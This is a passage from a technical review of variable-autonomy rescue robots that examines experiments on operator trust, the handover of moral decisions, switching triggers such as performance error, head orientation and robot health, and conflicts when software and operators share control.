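| 62% reliable | 88% | 28% |
| 78% reliable | 91% | 26% |
| 100% reliable | 97% | 12% |

Only the group with the perfect robot did significantly better than the manual group, both in targets found and in time. In the abstract, Gabrecht attributes the improvement to a robot "with an average of 97% reliability", which is easy to misread because 97 percent is the share of targets that people and robot found together. In a later chapter, she writes that autonomy helps above roughly 60 to 70 percent reliability. This is close to an earlier result by de Visser and Parasuraman, which she cites, but her own robot at 78 percent did not significantly beat manual driving.

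The experiment can't establish a threshold, because it included no robot between 78 and 100 percent. The groups were small, so a modest benefit at 78 percent could have gone undetected, and the averages do point toward a benefit. Gabrecht recruited the manual group afterwards instead of assigning people to it at random. Autonomous mode combined driving with target detection, so the results don't show which one helped. A fire service that has split its tasks into steps can test each step separately.

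Autonomy may free operators' attention even when it does not yet save time. Participants also had to count blue boxes on a second screen. The manual group got 55 percent right, compared with 72 percent in both groups whose robots made mistakes. Gabrecht points out that manual drivers had their hands on the controller when they needed to type, which may explain part of the gap. Workload scores did not differ significantly between the manual group and any other group.

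Operators' impressions are a poor basis for the reliability rating. Teams found fewer targets in the most cluttered buildings than in the simplest ones (88 against 93 percent), yet participants saw the robot perform better in the cluttered buildings (86 against 77 percent). Gabrecht attributes this to people overlooking the robot's mistakes, although she had also programmed it to be slightly more reliable there. In her next study, people again missed more of the robot's errors when the task was complex. Testers therefore need to compare the robot's log with the victims' known positions, and to run the same course by teleoperation.

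### Passing moral decisions to the operator

In the table, the incident commander chooses between victims, but someone or something first has to notice that the choice has come up. One solution is a team design pattern, a reusable description of how people and software share work in a recurring situation. The pattern also lists the requirements and drawbacks of sharing the work that way.

In the pattern Verhagen proposes for firefighting, developers first ask people which situations they consider morally sensitive and build a model of the answers into the robot. During the mission, the robot makes the ordinary decisions itself. When it classifies a situation as morally sensitive, it passes the decision to the operator and explains why it did so and what is at stake. The operator also supervises the robot, and can take over a decision the robot has kept or hand back one it has passed on.

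The pattern requires that the robot be good enough at recognising morally sensitive situations, that its explanations make the operator more aware of the moral issue, and that they not bias the operator's choice. The last two requirements are hard to satisfy together. An explanation that describes one victim's injuries in more detail than another's may push the operator towards the first victim, even if every word is accurate.

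The more dangerous weakness is that the robot may fail to recognise a moral decision and so make it itself, although nobody meant it to. Only the supervising operator can then prevent the error, and an overloaded or bored operator may miss it too. Reading the explanations also takes time, and there may be little of it when a building is burning.

Van der Waa and colleagues describe several ways to divide the work. In the simplest, a person watches all the work and steps in whenever a moral decision arises. The robot then needs no moral knowledge, but the person may be unable to keep up, especially when supervising several robots. In another, the person is free to do other work until the robot calls. The robot then has to bring them up to date before they can decide, which may take too long.

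In the most autonomous arrangement, the robot decides moral questions itself, using values that developers collected from people beforehand. No one then has to supervise it, and an investigator can trace its decisions to how the developers collected those values. But van der Waa and colleagues judged in 2020 that nobody could yet build such a system effectively. They also warned that it may be impossible to collect people's values adequately and that it is hard to know when to collect them again.

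Better software could remove the first of these objections, but the people who supplied the values would still never have seen this building or these victims. Tracing responsibility would then lead to people who had made no decision about the case.

Verhagen's pattern also depends on collected values, since the robot needs them to recognise what is sensitive. When the model is wrong, an overcautious robot asks the operator an unnecessary question, whereas a robot that decides by itself may act on the mistaken value. Designers can therefore set the robot to ask when in doubt and to hand the operator every situation on the fire service's agreed list, whatever its model predicts.

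### An experiment on who decides

Verhagen tested the pattern with 72 people in simulated fires. Each participant supervised two robots, one after the other, as each searched a 14-office building for victims. Four kinds of decision came up: whether to switch from searching to fighting the fire, whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate a victim first, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured.

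To predict how sensitive each decision was, Verhagen asked Rotterdam firefighters which features mattered, had 54 people rate example situations, and fitted a formula for each kind of decision. The formula for sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim was

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

*M* is the predicted moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6, and *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire; otherwise each is 0. If the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source, the score is 3.97 with 50 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left. The formula gives a lower score when the victim is close to the source, but it only predicts how people rated the examples and does not explain what matters morally.

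The less autonomous robot handed the participant every decision that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. In the example, the first robot would hand over both decisions and the second only the later one. Over the whole experiment, the less autonomous robot left 71 percent of decisions to the participant, and the more autonomous one left 19 percent. The two limits lie on either side of 4.2, the score at which people in the survey began to feel uncomfortable with a robot deciding.

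Participants overrode the less autonomous robot's allocations less often and reported more moral trust in it, averaging 5.81 out of 7 compared with 5.44 for the more autonomous robot. They trusted the two robots' competence about equally. Verhagen also scored meaningful human control as the lowest of five measures, including situation awareness and the sense of responsibility. The score averaged 51 percent with the less autonomous robot and 47 percent with the other, a significant but small difference.

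Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. The direct evidence for this is limited, because only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the robots differed. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference. The trust and agreement results, which come from the whole sample, also support this conclusion.

The experiment also compared three explanations, each shown to a different group. All participants saw the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw only this, another also saw how much each feature had contributed to the score, and the third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The group that saw the consequences took more decisions away from the robot than either of the others. With the more autonomous robot, this group took over more often as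 sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other groups' rates stayed flat.

Verhagen interprets this as people taking on greater moral responsibility. The behaviour fits that interpretation, but the overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V of 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). The explanations also did not significantly change the score for meaningful human control. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had seen the consequences cited control or responsibility five times as a reason for taking over, and those who had seen the features cited it four times. Participants who had received no extra information never cited it.

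Verhagen recruited the participants from the university and personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were under 35. Firefighters, who make such choices in their work, might respond differently. Verhagen also wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment. A robot in a real building would have to work them out from incomplete information and could get them wrong.

Still, the results favour a low threshold over a high one that relies on the operator to step in. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision that scored 4.2 or more, participants took over only 27 percent of the time. The less autonomous robot involved participants more, but the measure that covers time pressure and keeping an overview more often limited the control score (26 percent of cases, against 12 percent with the more autonomous robot). A fire service could start with a low threshold in training and raise it only if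 its operators cannot keep up with the questions.

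## Detecting when the robot should take over

A plan that divides work between the operator and the robot in advance covers only the conditions its designer expected. During a mission, the operator may turn away to answer the incident commander, or dust may block the robot's laser scanner. The control switcher, the software that decides when to change the level of autonomy, has to detect such events from what it can measure. It makes sense for the robot to take over if the operator is struggling or absent and the robot can do better, but most signals help assess only one of these two conditions.

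| Signal | What the software measures | How soon it reacts | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | How far the robot falls short of an ideal speed | After enough updates to rule out a brief stop | An operator who stops to look at something |
| Workload | Mistakes on a second task, brain activity, or load predicted from current tasks | From moments (prediction) to minutes (mistakes) | People who cope differently with the same load |
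| Inattention | Which way the operator's head is turned | After a short smoothing delay | Someone who faces the screen without taking it in |
| Estimated trust | The robot's recent success, as a predictor of trust | About half a minute to two minutes | Trust that the robot doesn't deserve |
| Robot health | Lack of progress, jolts, position errors, odd speeds, sensor noise | About 3 to 5 seconds for a stuck robot | A deliberate stop |
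| Hazards and deadlines | Heat, gas, slope, distance to an edge, time left | As fast as the sensor | Hazards nobody foresaw, and false alarms |

### Falling task performance

Chiou and colleagues built a switcher that compares the robot with an expert. The expert is a route-planning program that has a map and a destination, works out the shortest route, and continually reports how fast the robot should be moving along it. Its map leaves out any obstacles the robot has discovered on the way, so its speed is an optimistic upper limit. The raw error is the expert's speed minus the robot's actual speed:

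*e*(*t*) = *s*(expert) − *s*(robot)

This number jumps whenever the robot brakes, so the switcher smooths it. Each update keeps 94 percent of the old value and adds 6 percent of the new error:

*E*(*t*) = 0.06 *e*(*t*) + 0.94 *E*(*t* − 1)

The first version changed the level of autonomy whenever the smoothed error exceeded 0.07 metres per second, whether the robot or the operator was driving, so the same rule could trigger a takeover by either.

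The largest possible error was 0.1 m/s. The robot could drive at 0.4 m/s, but because of its acceleration limits, no new speed could differ from the current one by more than 0.1. An error of 0.1 therefore means that the robot is standing still when it should be driving. If the smoothed error starts at zero and the robot stays stuck, its value after *n* updates is

*E*(*n*) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ)

This gives 0.069 after 19 updates and 0.071 after 20, so the switch comes at the twentieth. No larger error is possible, so a switch can't come sooner if the smoothed value starts at zero. With a constant error of 0.05 m/s, the smoothed value climbs towards 0.05 and never reaches 0.07, so a robot that keeps moving slightly too slowly will never trigger a switch, however much time it loses.

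Twenty updates take two seconds if the software updates ten times per second and 20 seconds if it updates once per second, so a designer who copies the factor of 0.06 also has to match the update rate.

A larger smoothing factor makes the switcher react faster, but also makes it react to stops that don't matter. The table shows this for a threshold of 0.07. Its last column assumes that the robot pauses for six updates, for example to plan a turn, and then drives on normally.

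| Smoothing factor | Updates until a stuck robot triggers a switch | Highest smoothed error after a six-update pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 40 | 0.017 |
| 0.06 | 20 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 0.054 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 0.074 (false switch) |

Chiou and colleagues took their two values from people's behaviour. In an earlier experiment, operators had changed the level of autonomy themselves, with a button, whenever they thought it would help. The researchers replayed the recorded robot movements through the switcher, tried many combinations of smoothing factor and threshold, and compared the switches it proposed with those the operators had made. The cost of a combination for one trial was

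*j* = Σ |*t*(predicted) − *t*(actual)| + *c* × *p*

The sum is over the time gaps between the switcher's changes and the operator's. Here *c* is the number of predicted switches that were not close to any of the operator's, and *p* is the penalty for each. The values 0.06 and 0.07 gave the lowest total cost across all operators.

The operators were an imperfect model to copy, because a switcher fitted to their data partly reproduces personal habits. They switched when performance dropped, but also because they preferred one level or expected trouble ahead. Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, describes one operator who switched 37 times in a single trial, briefly taking the controls at sharp corners where he felt the robot was driving badly. The 16 operators who returned for the next experiment had averaged about ten switches.

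When a few people tried the threshold version, it switched far too often, even though the fitting had penalised excess switches. Chiou and colleagues called it intrusive and impractical. The error formula can cause some of these switches. When an operator backs the robot out of a dead end, the robot's negative speed produces a large error, so the switcher may take control while the operator is solving the problem.

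The replacement uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The smoothed error can be "small", "medium" or "large", each to a degree between 0 and 1, and the categories overlap. Three rules use them:

- If the error is small or medium, do not switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, do not switch.

The system applies the rule whose conditions are true to the highest degree. At a smoothed error of 0.07, "large" is true to a degree of 0.25 and "medium" to a degree of 0.67, so control does not switch. The two degrees are equal at an error of about 0.074, which a stuck robot reaches after 22 updates. When the robot is standing still or driving forward, the new version therefore waits only slightly longer than the old one before switching. The larger difference is that the new version never switches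 while the robot is clearly reversing.

Large errors can have harmless causes other than reversing. An operator who stops beside a possible victim produces the same error as one who has fainted, and a sensible detour around fresh rubble also raises the error, because the rubble isn't on the expert's map. The method also requires a mapped area and a known destination, which a team searching a collapsed building may not have. Finally, switching control helps only if the other party can drive better, which isn't the case when smoke blocks the scanner while the operator is busy on the radio.

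### Workload and inattention

A switcher can instead look for signs that the operator has too much to do. In 2003, Mark Neerincx described mental load in terms of how much of the available time a person's tasks fill, how demanding the information is to process, and how often the person has to switch tasks. He and colleagues later adapted this approach to estimate a rescue-robot operator's load in real time. An EU-funded project used a model of this kind to manage how busy people were and how demanding their work was.

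Such a model needs no sensors on the operator and can react as soon as a new task starts. But it covers only the tasks its designers included, so it may miss a commander's question or a nearby alarm. It also doesn't account for differences between operators. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) raise this objection to model-based triggers in general in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, and prefer to measure each operator's performance.

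In the main experiment, 16 young adults supervised a drone and a ground vehicle on simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the drone, decided whether the ground vehicle should go around obstacles, and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on the map changed position. Halfway through, after four changes, the software checked how many the participant had noticed. If it was fewer than half, the software took over target identification for the rest of the mission. In other missions, the software either took over at that point regardless of how many changes the participant had noticed, or did not take over at all.

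| Second half of the mission | No automation | Always switched on | Switched on below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed 57.8 percent of the map changes with the adaptive version and 42.9 percent when the automation always came on. That difference and the difference in workload were statistically significant, but the adaptive version's advantage on the situation questions was not.

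The experiment gives good evidence that taking a task away from a busy operator helps, but much weaker evidence that the trigger helps. The participants noticed so little that the adaptive version switched on in 60 of its 64 missions, at the same moment and with the same automation as the fixed version. Better timing can therefore hardly explain why the adaptive version did better. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded participants who had not triggered the automation.

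Four map changes are also too few to measure reliably how well a person notices them. A person who notices 60 percent of changes in the long run still has an 18 percent chance of catching fewer than two of the four and triggering the automation. One who notices only 30 percent has a 35 percent chance of catching at least two and getting no help. Using more changes would make the measurement steadier but slower, and four already took two and a half minutes.

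The robot's own alerts can also distort the measurement. In a preliminary experiment, 16 participants noticed 35 percent of map changes while working with the drone, but only 13 percent when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing. Operators who respond promptly to an alert may therefore appear inattentive on the test used to decide whether to take work away from them.

Brain activity can reveal an operator's mental load without a second task, but measuring it requires electrodes. *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (2021) rejects electrodes as intrusive and uses a camera to measure how far the operator's head turns left or right. Software smooths the angle, using settings derived from earlier recordings of operators doing a second task, and estimates whether the operator is available to drive. The method tracks the head rather than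 the eyes because head turns are easier to see. It can't distinguish an operator who has turned to chat from one who is checking a floor plan to choose the next route.

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added this signal to the expert-guided switcher. They also added an estimate of where the operator is heading, based on the robot's direction and its distance from places worth exploring. Their software goes through its rules in order and applies the first that fits:

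1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, leave it in control.
2. If the operator is looking away while driving, the robot takes over.
3. If the operator is looking away, has stopped, and is not exploring, the robot takes over.
4. If the operator is exploring, leave them in control.
5. Otherwise, apply the three fuzzy rules about error and reversing.

If the commander asks a question while the operator is driving down a ramp, the second rule lets the robot continue. If the operator has stopped beside a possible victim and turns to report it, the fourth rule keeps the robot there.

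Thirteen people tried both switchers in a simulated disaster site where they had to find and inspect several objects. The new switcher made an average of 5.5 changes per trial, and the old one made 11.6. Collisions fell from 1.23 per trial with the old switcher to 0.23 with the new one. The experimenters also counted about half as many conflicts for control, in which the operator and switcher repeatedly reverse each other's changes. Completion time and workload did not differ significantly.

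The old switcher had averaged just 1.3 changes per trial in a simulation by Chiou and colleagues, where people only had to drive to a point and back. The sites and participants differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference between the two averages fits the explanation that the error signal registers searching as bad driving. Most rescue missions involve searching. The remedy works only if the software is told in advance which places are worth exploring, and a victim may be somewhere else.

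### Estimated trust

Trust affects whether an operator will accept a takeover, so some researchers want the robot to estimate it. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. The researchers tried to predict these reports by comparing the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with their longer-term rate.

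The best-fitting models used the previous 30 seconds of data for the whole group and up to two minutes for some subgroups, so the estimate can't react to a sudden problem. One model for everyone also worked poorly. The researchers sorted people into three types, which they called ambivalent (59 percent), pessimistic (33 percent) and optimistic (8 percent). For the pessimistic type, the fitted equation has a negative coefficient for performance, so finding survivors faster lowers the predicted trust if everything else stays the same. This may be a quirk of the data, but it makes the equation a poor basis for deciding whether the robot or the operator should drive.

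Williams and colleagues have not yet used the trust estimate to change what the robots do. It would be a flawed trigger for takeover because it measures the operator's attitude rather than the robot's ability. When an operator has high trust in a failing robot, a person should look more closely, but a system that switched control based on trust would leave the robot in charge. Even a correct model could mislead in a building with few victims, where the robots would find nobody for long periods while searching well. It would be safer to use the estimate to predict when an operator is likely to reverse a takeover triggered by other signals.

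### The robot's own health

Before taking control from a distracted operator, the software should check whether the robot is fit to drive. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, borrow the idea of vital signs from hospitals. They use five measurements and convert each into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning that it is likely to perform badly or break down:

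- **Progress:** the robot is not getting closer to its goal, or is moving away from it.
- **Jolts:** sudden changes in vertical acceleration suggest that it may tip over.
- **Position error:** two estimates of its position drift apart, for example because the wheels are spinning on the spot. The probability rises by 0.2 for each second this lasts and reaches 1 after five seconds.
- **Speed:** the robot is almost stationary or exceeds its normal maximum. The probability is about 0.1 after one second, 0.7 after three and 0.9 after four.
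- **Laser noise:** random errors in the scanner's readings make the map unreliable.

The method adds these probabilities and scales the total to get a single value, *p*. The robot's health over a period is the sum of *p* × log *p*. This sum is usually negative, and a lower number is meant to indicate worse health.

That formula can give misleading scores because *p* × log *p* is zero when *p* is 0, falls until *p* is about 0.37, and then rises back to zero when *p* is 1. If all five signals were at their worst, the robot would get the same score as a perfectly healthy one. This may never have mattered in the experiments, where the score fell as conditions got worse, but anyone reusing the formula in a switcher could avoid the problem by using *p* directly.

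In simulation, a wheeled robot drove itself through ten versions of a course, 15 times each, with different amounts of rough ground and laser noise. Its average health score and completion time had a correlation of −0.93, so it tended to take longer when its average health score was lower. The correlation was −0.77 for a real robot that drove three versions of a course 14 times each. The real robot failed to finish five times, and its health score dropped below −1.4 when it got stuck or failed.

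These correlations compare averages over whole runs, so they show that the score reflects how badly a run went, but not how much warning it gives before a failure. The speed signal looks the same whether the robot is stuck or parked. On the easiest real course, health dipped for about ten seconds while the robot slowed to plan a way around obstacles, and recovered without help.

Low robot health is mainly a reason for the operator to take over, and it is better used to block a robot takeover than to trigger one. The rules of Panagopoulos and colleagues have no such check, so the robot takes over when the operator looks away, even if its scanner is too noisy to steer by. A designer could add a higher-priority rule that makes a robot in poor health stop and call the operator instead. Operators can also use the health score themselves. When eight people saw it as a health bar like those in video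 games, they paid more attention and took control more often, according to *Robot Health Indicator* (2023).

### Hazards and deadlines

Some events should trigger a takeover even when the operator is coping well. Parasuraman and colleagues call these critical events and give the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences when a particular attack begins. A rescue robot could likewise take over in response to a sudden rise in temperature, a dangerous slope or the edge of a stairwell.

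The timing of the warning and the takeover depends on how long the operator and the robot each need to respond. Suppose a robot is driving at 0.4 m/s towards an edge two metres away, which it will reach in five seconds. If the operator needs four seconds to notice a warning and react, and the robot needs one second to brake, the robot must give the warning immediately. It can wait to take over until it is 0.4 metres from the edge, plus a safety margin, which gives the operator the best chance to act first. These numbers are invented, and a fire service would have to measure its own operators' reaction times during realistic work.

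Because the designers choose these events in advance, a commander can review the list and crews can practise with it. But the list will be incomplete, and the robot will take over even if the operator has already seen the danger. False alarms are likely on the uneven ground where rescue robots work. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a laser scanner may register such ground as an obstacle. The takeover should therefore usually only stop the robot or back it away, which an operator can easily undo.

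### Switching before the problem

All the signals above respond to something that has already started or is close by. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested a switcher that looks further ahead. It divides the planned route into sections and identifies the difficulties in each, such as rough ground or laser noise. It then looks up the robot's average health when it met those difficulties in earlier simulations, both under the operator's control and when driving itself. Before each section, it selects the level of autonomy with the higher expected health.

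Fourteen people used this switcher and the expert-guided one in a simulated navigation task.

| Average per trial | Expert-guided | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Share of time the operator drove | 36% | 45% |
| Time per answer on a second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |
| Total driving time | 171 s | 178 s |

The first three differences were significant, but those in driving time, health and workload were not. Nine participants preferred the predictive switcher, one preferred the other, and four felt no difference. Conflicts may have fallen partly because the predictive switcher left more of the work to people, who then had less time for the second task. The researchers had also programmed in which difficulty each part of the route presented. A robot in a real building would have to recognise these difficulties itself, and a prediction can't account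 for a ceiling that falls after the robot has planned its route.

The participant who preferred the older switcher said its mistakes were silly but easy to notice, while the predictive one might make "smarter mistakes" that were harder to detect. Ramesh and colleagues want to combine the two approaches so that the robot can plan for known difficulties and still react to new ones. In *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots*, Braun, Ramesh and colleagues propose using robot health to gradually blend the operator's steering with the software's. This would avoid abrupt changes but could make it less clear who is driving.

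Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these triggers to more robots and more kinds of operator state. In his thesis, *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming*, Ramesh (2025) used robot health to show an operator which of several robots needed attention first. He reports better task performance and a lower risk of robot failure, with no increase in workload. Unlike most such systems, *MOSAIC* (2026), which is designed for teams of different kinds of robots, has its robots work by themselves whenever they can and drop to a lower level of autonomy when they need a person. Its software therefore has to detect when to give up control more often than when to take it.

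The operator's emotional state is a newer candidate for triggering a takeover. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an experiment comparing how different forms of automated intervention affect operators' emotions and performance. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, controlled a two-armed robot. The emotional effects matter for any trigger based on stress, because a takeover that annoys the operator could raise the measured stress that triggered it. With groups this small, the experiment can reliably detect only large effects.

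*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found that when the robot's software chose the level of autonomy, rather than the operators themselves, people completed the task more efficiently and with less workload but had poorer situation awareness. A fire service that tunes its takeover triggers only for speed and workload could therefore leave an operator not knowing where the robot is. It should also measure situation awareness in the same trials, soon after the robot takes over, because the operator may then have to take control back.

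## Settling who may switch control and whose decision prevails

An operator may stop driving on purpose, so a control switcher that correctly detects the stop can still take over when it shouldn't. A fire service therefore has to decide who or what may change the level of autonomy, and what happens when the operator and the software select different levels.

Under human-initiated control, it is always clear who made a change, but operators have to notice, while busy with other tasks, that a change would help. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, cite Baker and Yanco's finding that operators rarely change autonomy levels even when doing so would improve their performance. Under robot-initiated control, operators don't have to watch for useful changes, but they can't reverse a bad one.

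Under Jiang and Arkin's (2015) strict definition, control is mixed-initiative only if each party has the authority to intervene and seize it. If the software can only recommend a change, control is still human-initiated, no matter how often the operator follows the advice.

Mixed control also provides a fallback if the operator collapses or can't reach the controls. Chiou and colleagues argue that this fallback would make mixed control worth having even if it were no faster than human-initiated control, though they did not test the fallback.

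### A search with 200 robots

Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared all three arrangements in a simulated wilderness search. One person supervised 200 robots that had ten minutes to find five missing people. Ten of each missing person's belongings lay around them as clues, among hundreds of unrelated objects. The robots reported what they found, and the supervisor accepted or rejected each item.

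Under robot-initiated control, the robots chose their own areas and swept them in lines 30 metres apart. When the supervisor recognised a belonging, some robots searched around it in lines six metres apart. Under human-initiated control, the supervisor ordered every change, and robots that finished an assigned area waited for instructions. Under mixed control, the supervisor could send robots anywhere, but a robot that finished its area chose the next one itself.

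In Hardin and Goodrich's first experiment, with 12 people, the arrangement made no significant difference to the main results. For the second, with 18 people, they made the robots slower and half as likely to spot an object, which made human guidance more valuable.

| Second experiment | Robot-initiated | Human-initiated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
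| Estimated chance of success | Lowest | Second | Highest (about 57%) |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time robots spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Simulation steps to judge an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The estimated chance of success is the probability that a missing person is in the searched area, multiplied by the probability that a robot passing through would detect them. Searching likely places therefore raises the estimate even if a run finds nobody. Mixed control had the highest estimated chance of success but tied with human-initiated control on the number of people found. Frasheri, Cürüklü and colleagues, in *Adaptive Autonomy in a Search and Rescue Scenario*, later described mixed control as the best scheme for individuals found, which overstates the result.

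Supervisors under mixed control often overrode the robots' choices and sometimes sent robots a long way when closer ones were free. This wasted travel time but did little harm overall, because the other robots kept searching. Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed control needs people and robots with complementary abilities, robots that can make progress without waiting for a person, and an interface that lets the supervisor direct many robots quickly. A team with one robot can't keep making progress in the same way, because no other robot is searching while the operator and the software disagree.

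### Two trials with one robot

Chiou and colleagues published two such trials together in 2021. In the first, people drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner made the robot's own navigation unreliable. In another, the experimenter gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects, and the operator had to say whether they were the same object seen from different angles. A well-timed switch to the operator in the first area, or to the robot in the second, could therefore save time.

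| Simulated robot, 16 people | Human-initiated | Robot-initiated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Time on the card task | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of level per trial | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| Collisions per trial | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

The differences in completion time were all significant, but the differences in collisions were not. With either kind of software switching, people finished the cards about as quickly as when they had no robot to drive (34 seconds). One participant explained that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

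However, the human-initiated runs came from an experiment that the same 16 people had done seven months earlier, so learning may explain part of the gain. The comparison between robot-initiated and mixed control is fairer, because each person tried both in the later experiment and Chiou and colleagues varied the order. Mixed control was 18 seconds, or about 5 percent, faster. Practice may explain part of this difference too, since participants had learned when to switch in the earlier experiment and could use that skill only under mixed control.

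Under mixed control, the software made 1.3 of the 13.6 changes. People who had switched often in the earlier experiment did so again (a correlation of 0.85), which suggests much of their switching was habit. With only three changes per trial, robot-initiated control produced faster times than human-initiated control had earlier.

Robot-initiated control also had the lowest workload score, probably because operators didn't have to think about switching. But *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* reported poorer situation awareness with it, so a fire service shouldn't choose it for its low workload alone.

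The second trial used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the earlier trial, searched three areas in a mock rescue. Each area contained a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. After leaving each area, the operator had to mark the victim, the hazard and the robot's route on a paper floor plan. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser scanner, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the video and commands.

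| Real robot, 12 people | Teleoperation | Human-initiated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean completion time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Time on the floor plan | 60.3 s | 54.0 s | 54.8 s |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of level per trial | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

This time, every participant tried all three arrangements, in varied orders. Human-initiated control was significantly faster than teleoperation. Mixed control did not differ significantly in speed from either, so the trial does not establish that it was slower than human-initiated control. Workload was significantly lower with human-initiated control than with teleoperation, and mixed control fell just short of a significant reduction.

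For a team with one robot and an operator able to switch levels, the second trial is the better guide because it had a real robot, a search task and no seven-month gap. It supports giving the operator a button to change the level, but doesn't show that letting the software change the level too improves results further.

### How the operator and the software came into conflict

In the second trial, some operators left the planned route to the centre of a search area to read a hazard sign up close or in better light. Others struggled to get past the box in the doorway. In both cases, the software detected a drop in performance and switched to autonomous driving, and operators who hadn't finished took control back. Chiou and colleagues consider this conflict over control the main reason mixed control did worse than in the simulation.

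The number of changes fits this explanation. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1 changes per trial and operators made the other 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only operators could switch. The extra 2.6 could mean that operators reversed about three-quarters of the software's changes, although the researchers did not count reversals directly.

Trials in which the software made more changes also took longer (correlation of 0.68). Either the conflict slowed people down, or the software intervened more often when someone was already slow. Many participants said they generally trusted the software but also felt restricted and found it intrusive at times. Some considered it redundant because switching themselves was easy enough.

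Tests with simulated operators can miss this problem. Jiang and Odom tested a robot that could take over a search for ten victims when the operator seemed to spend too long in one place. Their simulated novice moved at random, their expert knew where all the victims were, and their intermediate operator behaved like each half the time. Over 30 simulated runs, the takeovers significantly helped the novice and the intermediate operator but made no significant difference to the expert, whom the robot rarely interrupted.

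None of these simulated operators tried to take control back. A real operator might stay in one place because they heard someone tapping under the rubble, and the robot's rule would count that as a poor search.

### Inferring what the operator intends

If the software could detect that the operator was inspecting a sign, it would not need to take over. Panagopoulos and colleagues built a switcher that estimates where the operator is heading. It averaged 4.77 conflicts per trial, compared with 9.92 for the older, expert-guided switcher. Total changes of level, whether made by the operator or the software, fell from 28.15 to 16.38.

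The software also made about half as many changes, so the number of conflicts per software change stayed nearly the same, at 0.86 with the old switcher and 0.87 with the new one. This suggests that conflict fell because the software intervened less often, rather than because operators accepted its interventions more readily. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of estimating intent from that of detecting inattention.

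Fewer interruptions are an improvement, but almost five conflicts per trial are too many to leave unresolved. The system needs a rule for resolving these conflicts, both when the software misinterprets the operator and when it interprets the operator correctly but calculates that another action is better.

### Pauses and veto periods

A simple rule is to prevent the software from switching again too soon, but a pause of a couple of seconds did not prevent conflict in the trials by Chiou and colleagues. In both trials, the switcher reset its error measure for that long after every change and could not switch during the reset. Operators probably needed more time to finish what they were doing.

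Suppose the pause lasts two seconds and the software then takes over once the robot has stood still for another two seconds. An operator who spends 15 seconds reading a sign, and takes control back immediately each time, will face three interruptions. A ten-second pause would reduce this to one. But if the operator fainted just after taking control, the robot would then stand still for 12 seconds instead of four.

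A better rule might depend on the reason for the takeover. Once the operator has reversed a takeover, the software would need new evidence before trying again, such as a rise in temperature or a failure to answer a prompt. The robot staying still would not count, because the operator has already shown that this was intentional.

The software can also ask before it acts. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes preset sequences that specify who may decide, in what order and for how long. In its notation, H(5)A means that the human has five units of time to decide, after which the software agent decides. The sequence can also include changes to the team's plans. For example, a robot might tell a crew that it will reach the stairwell late, which gives the operator more time to answer.

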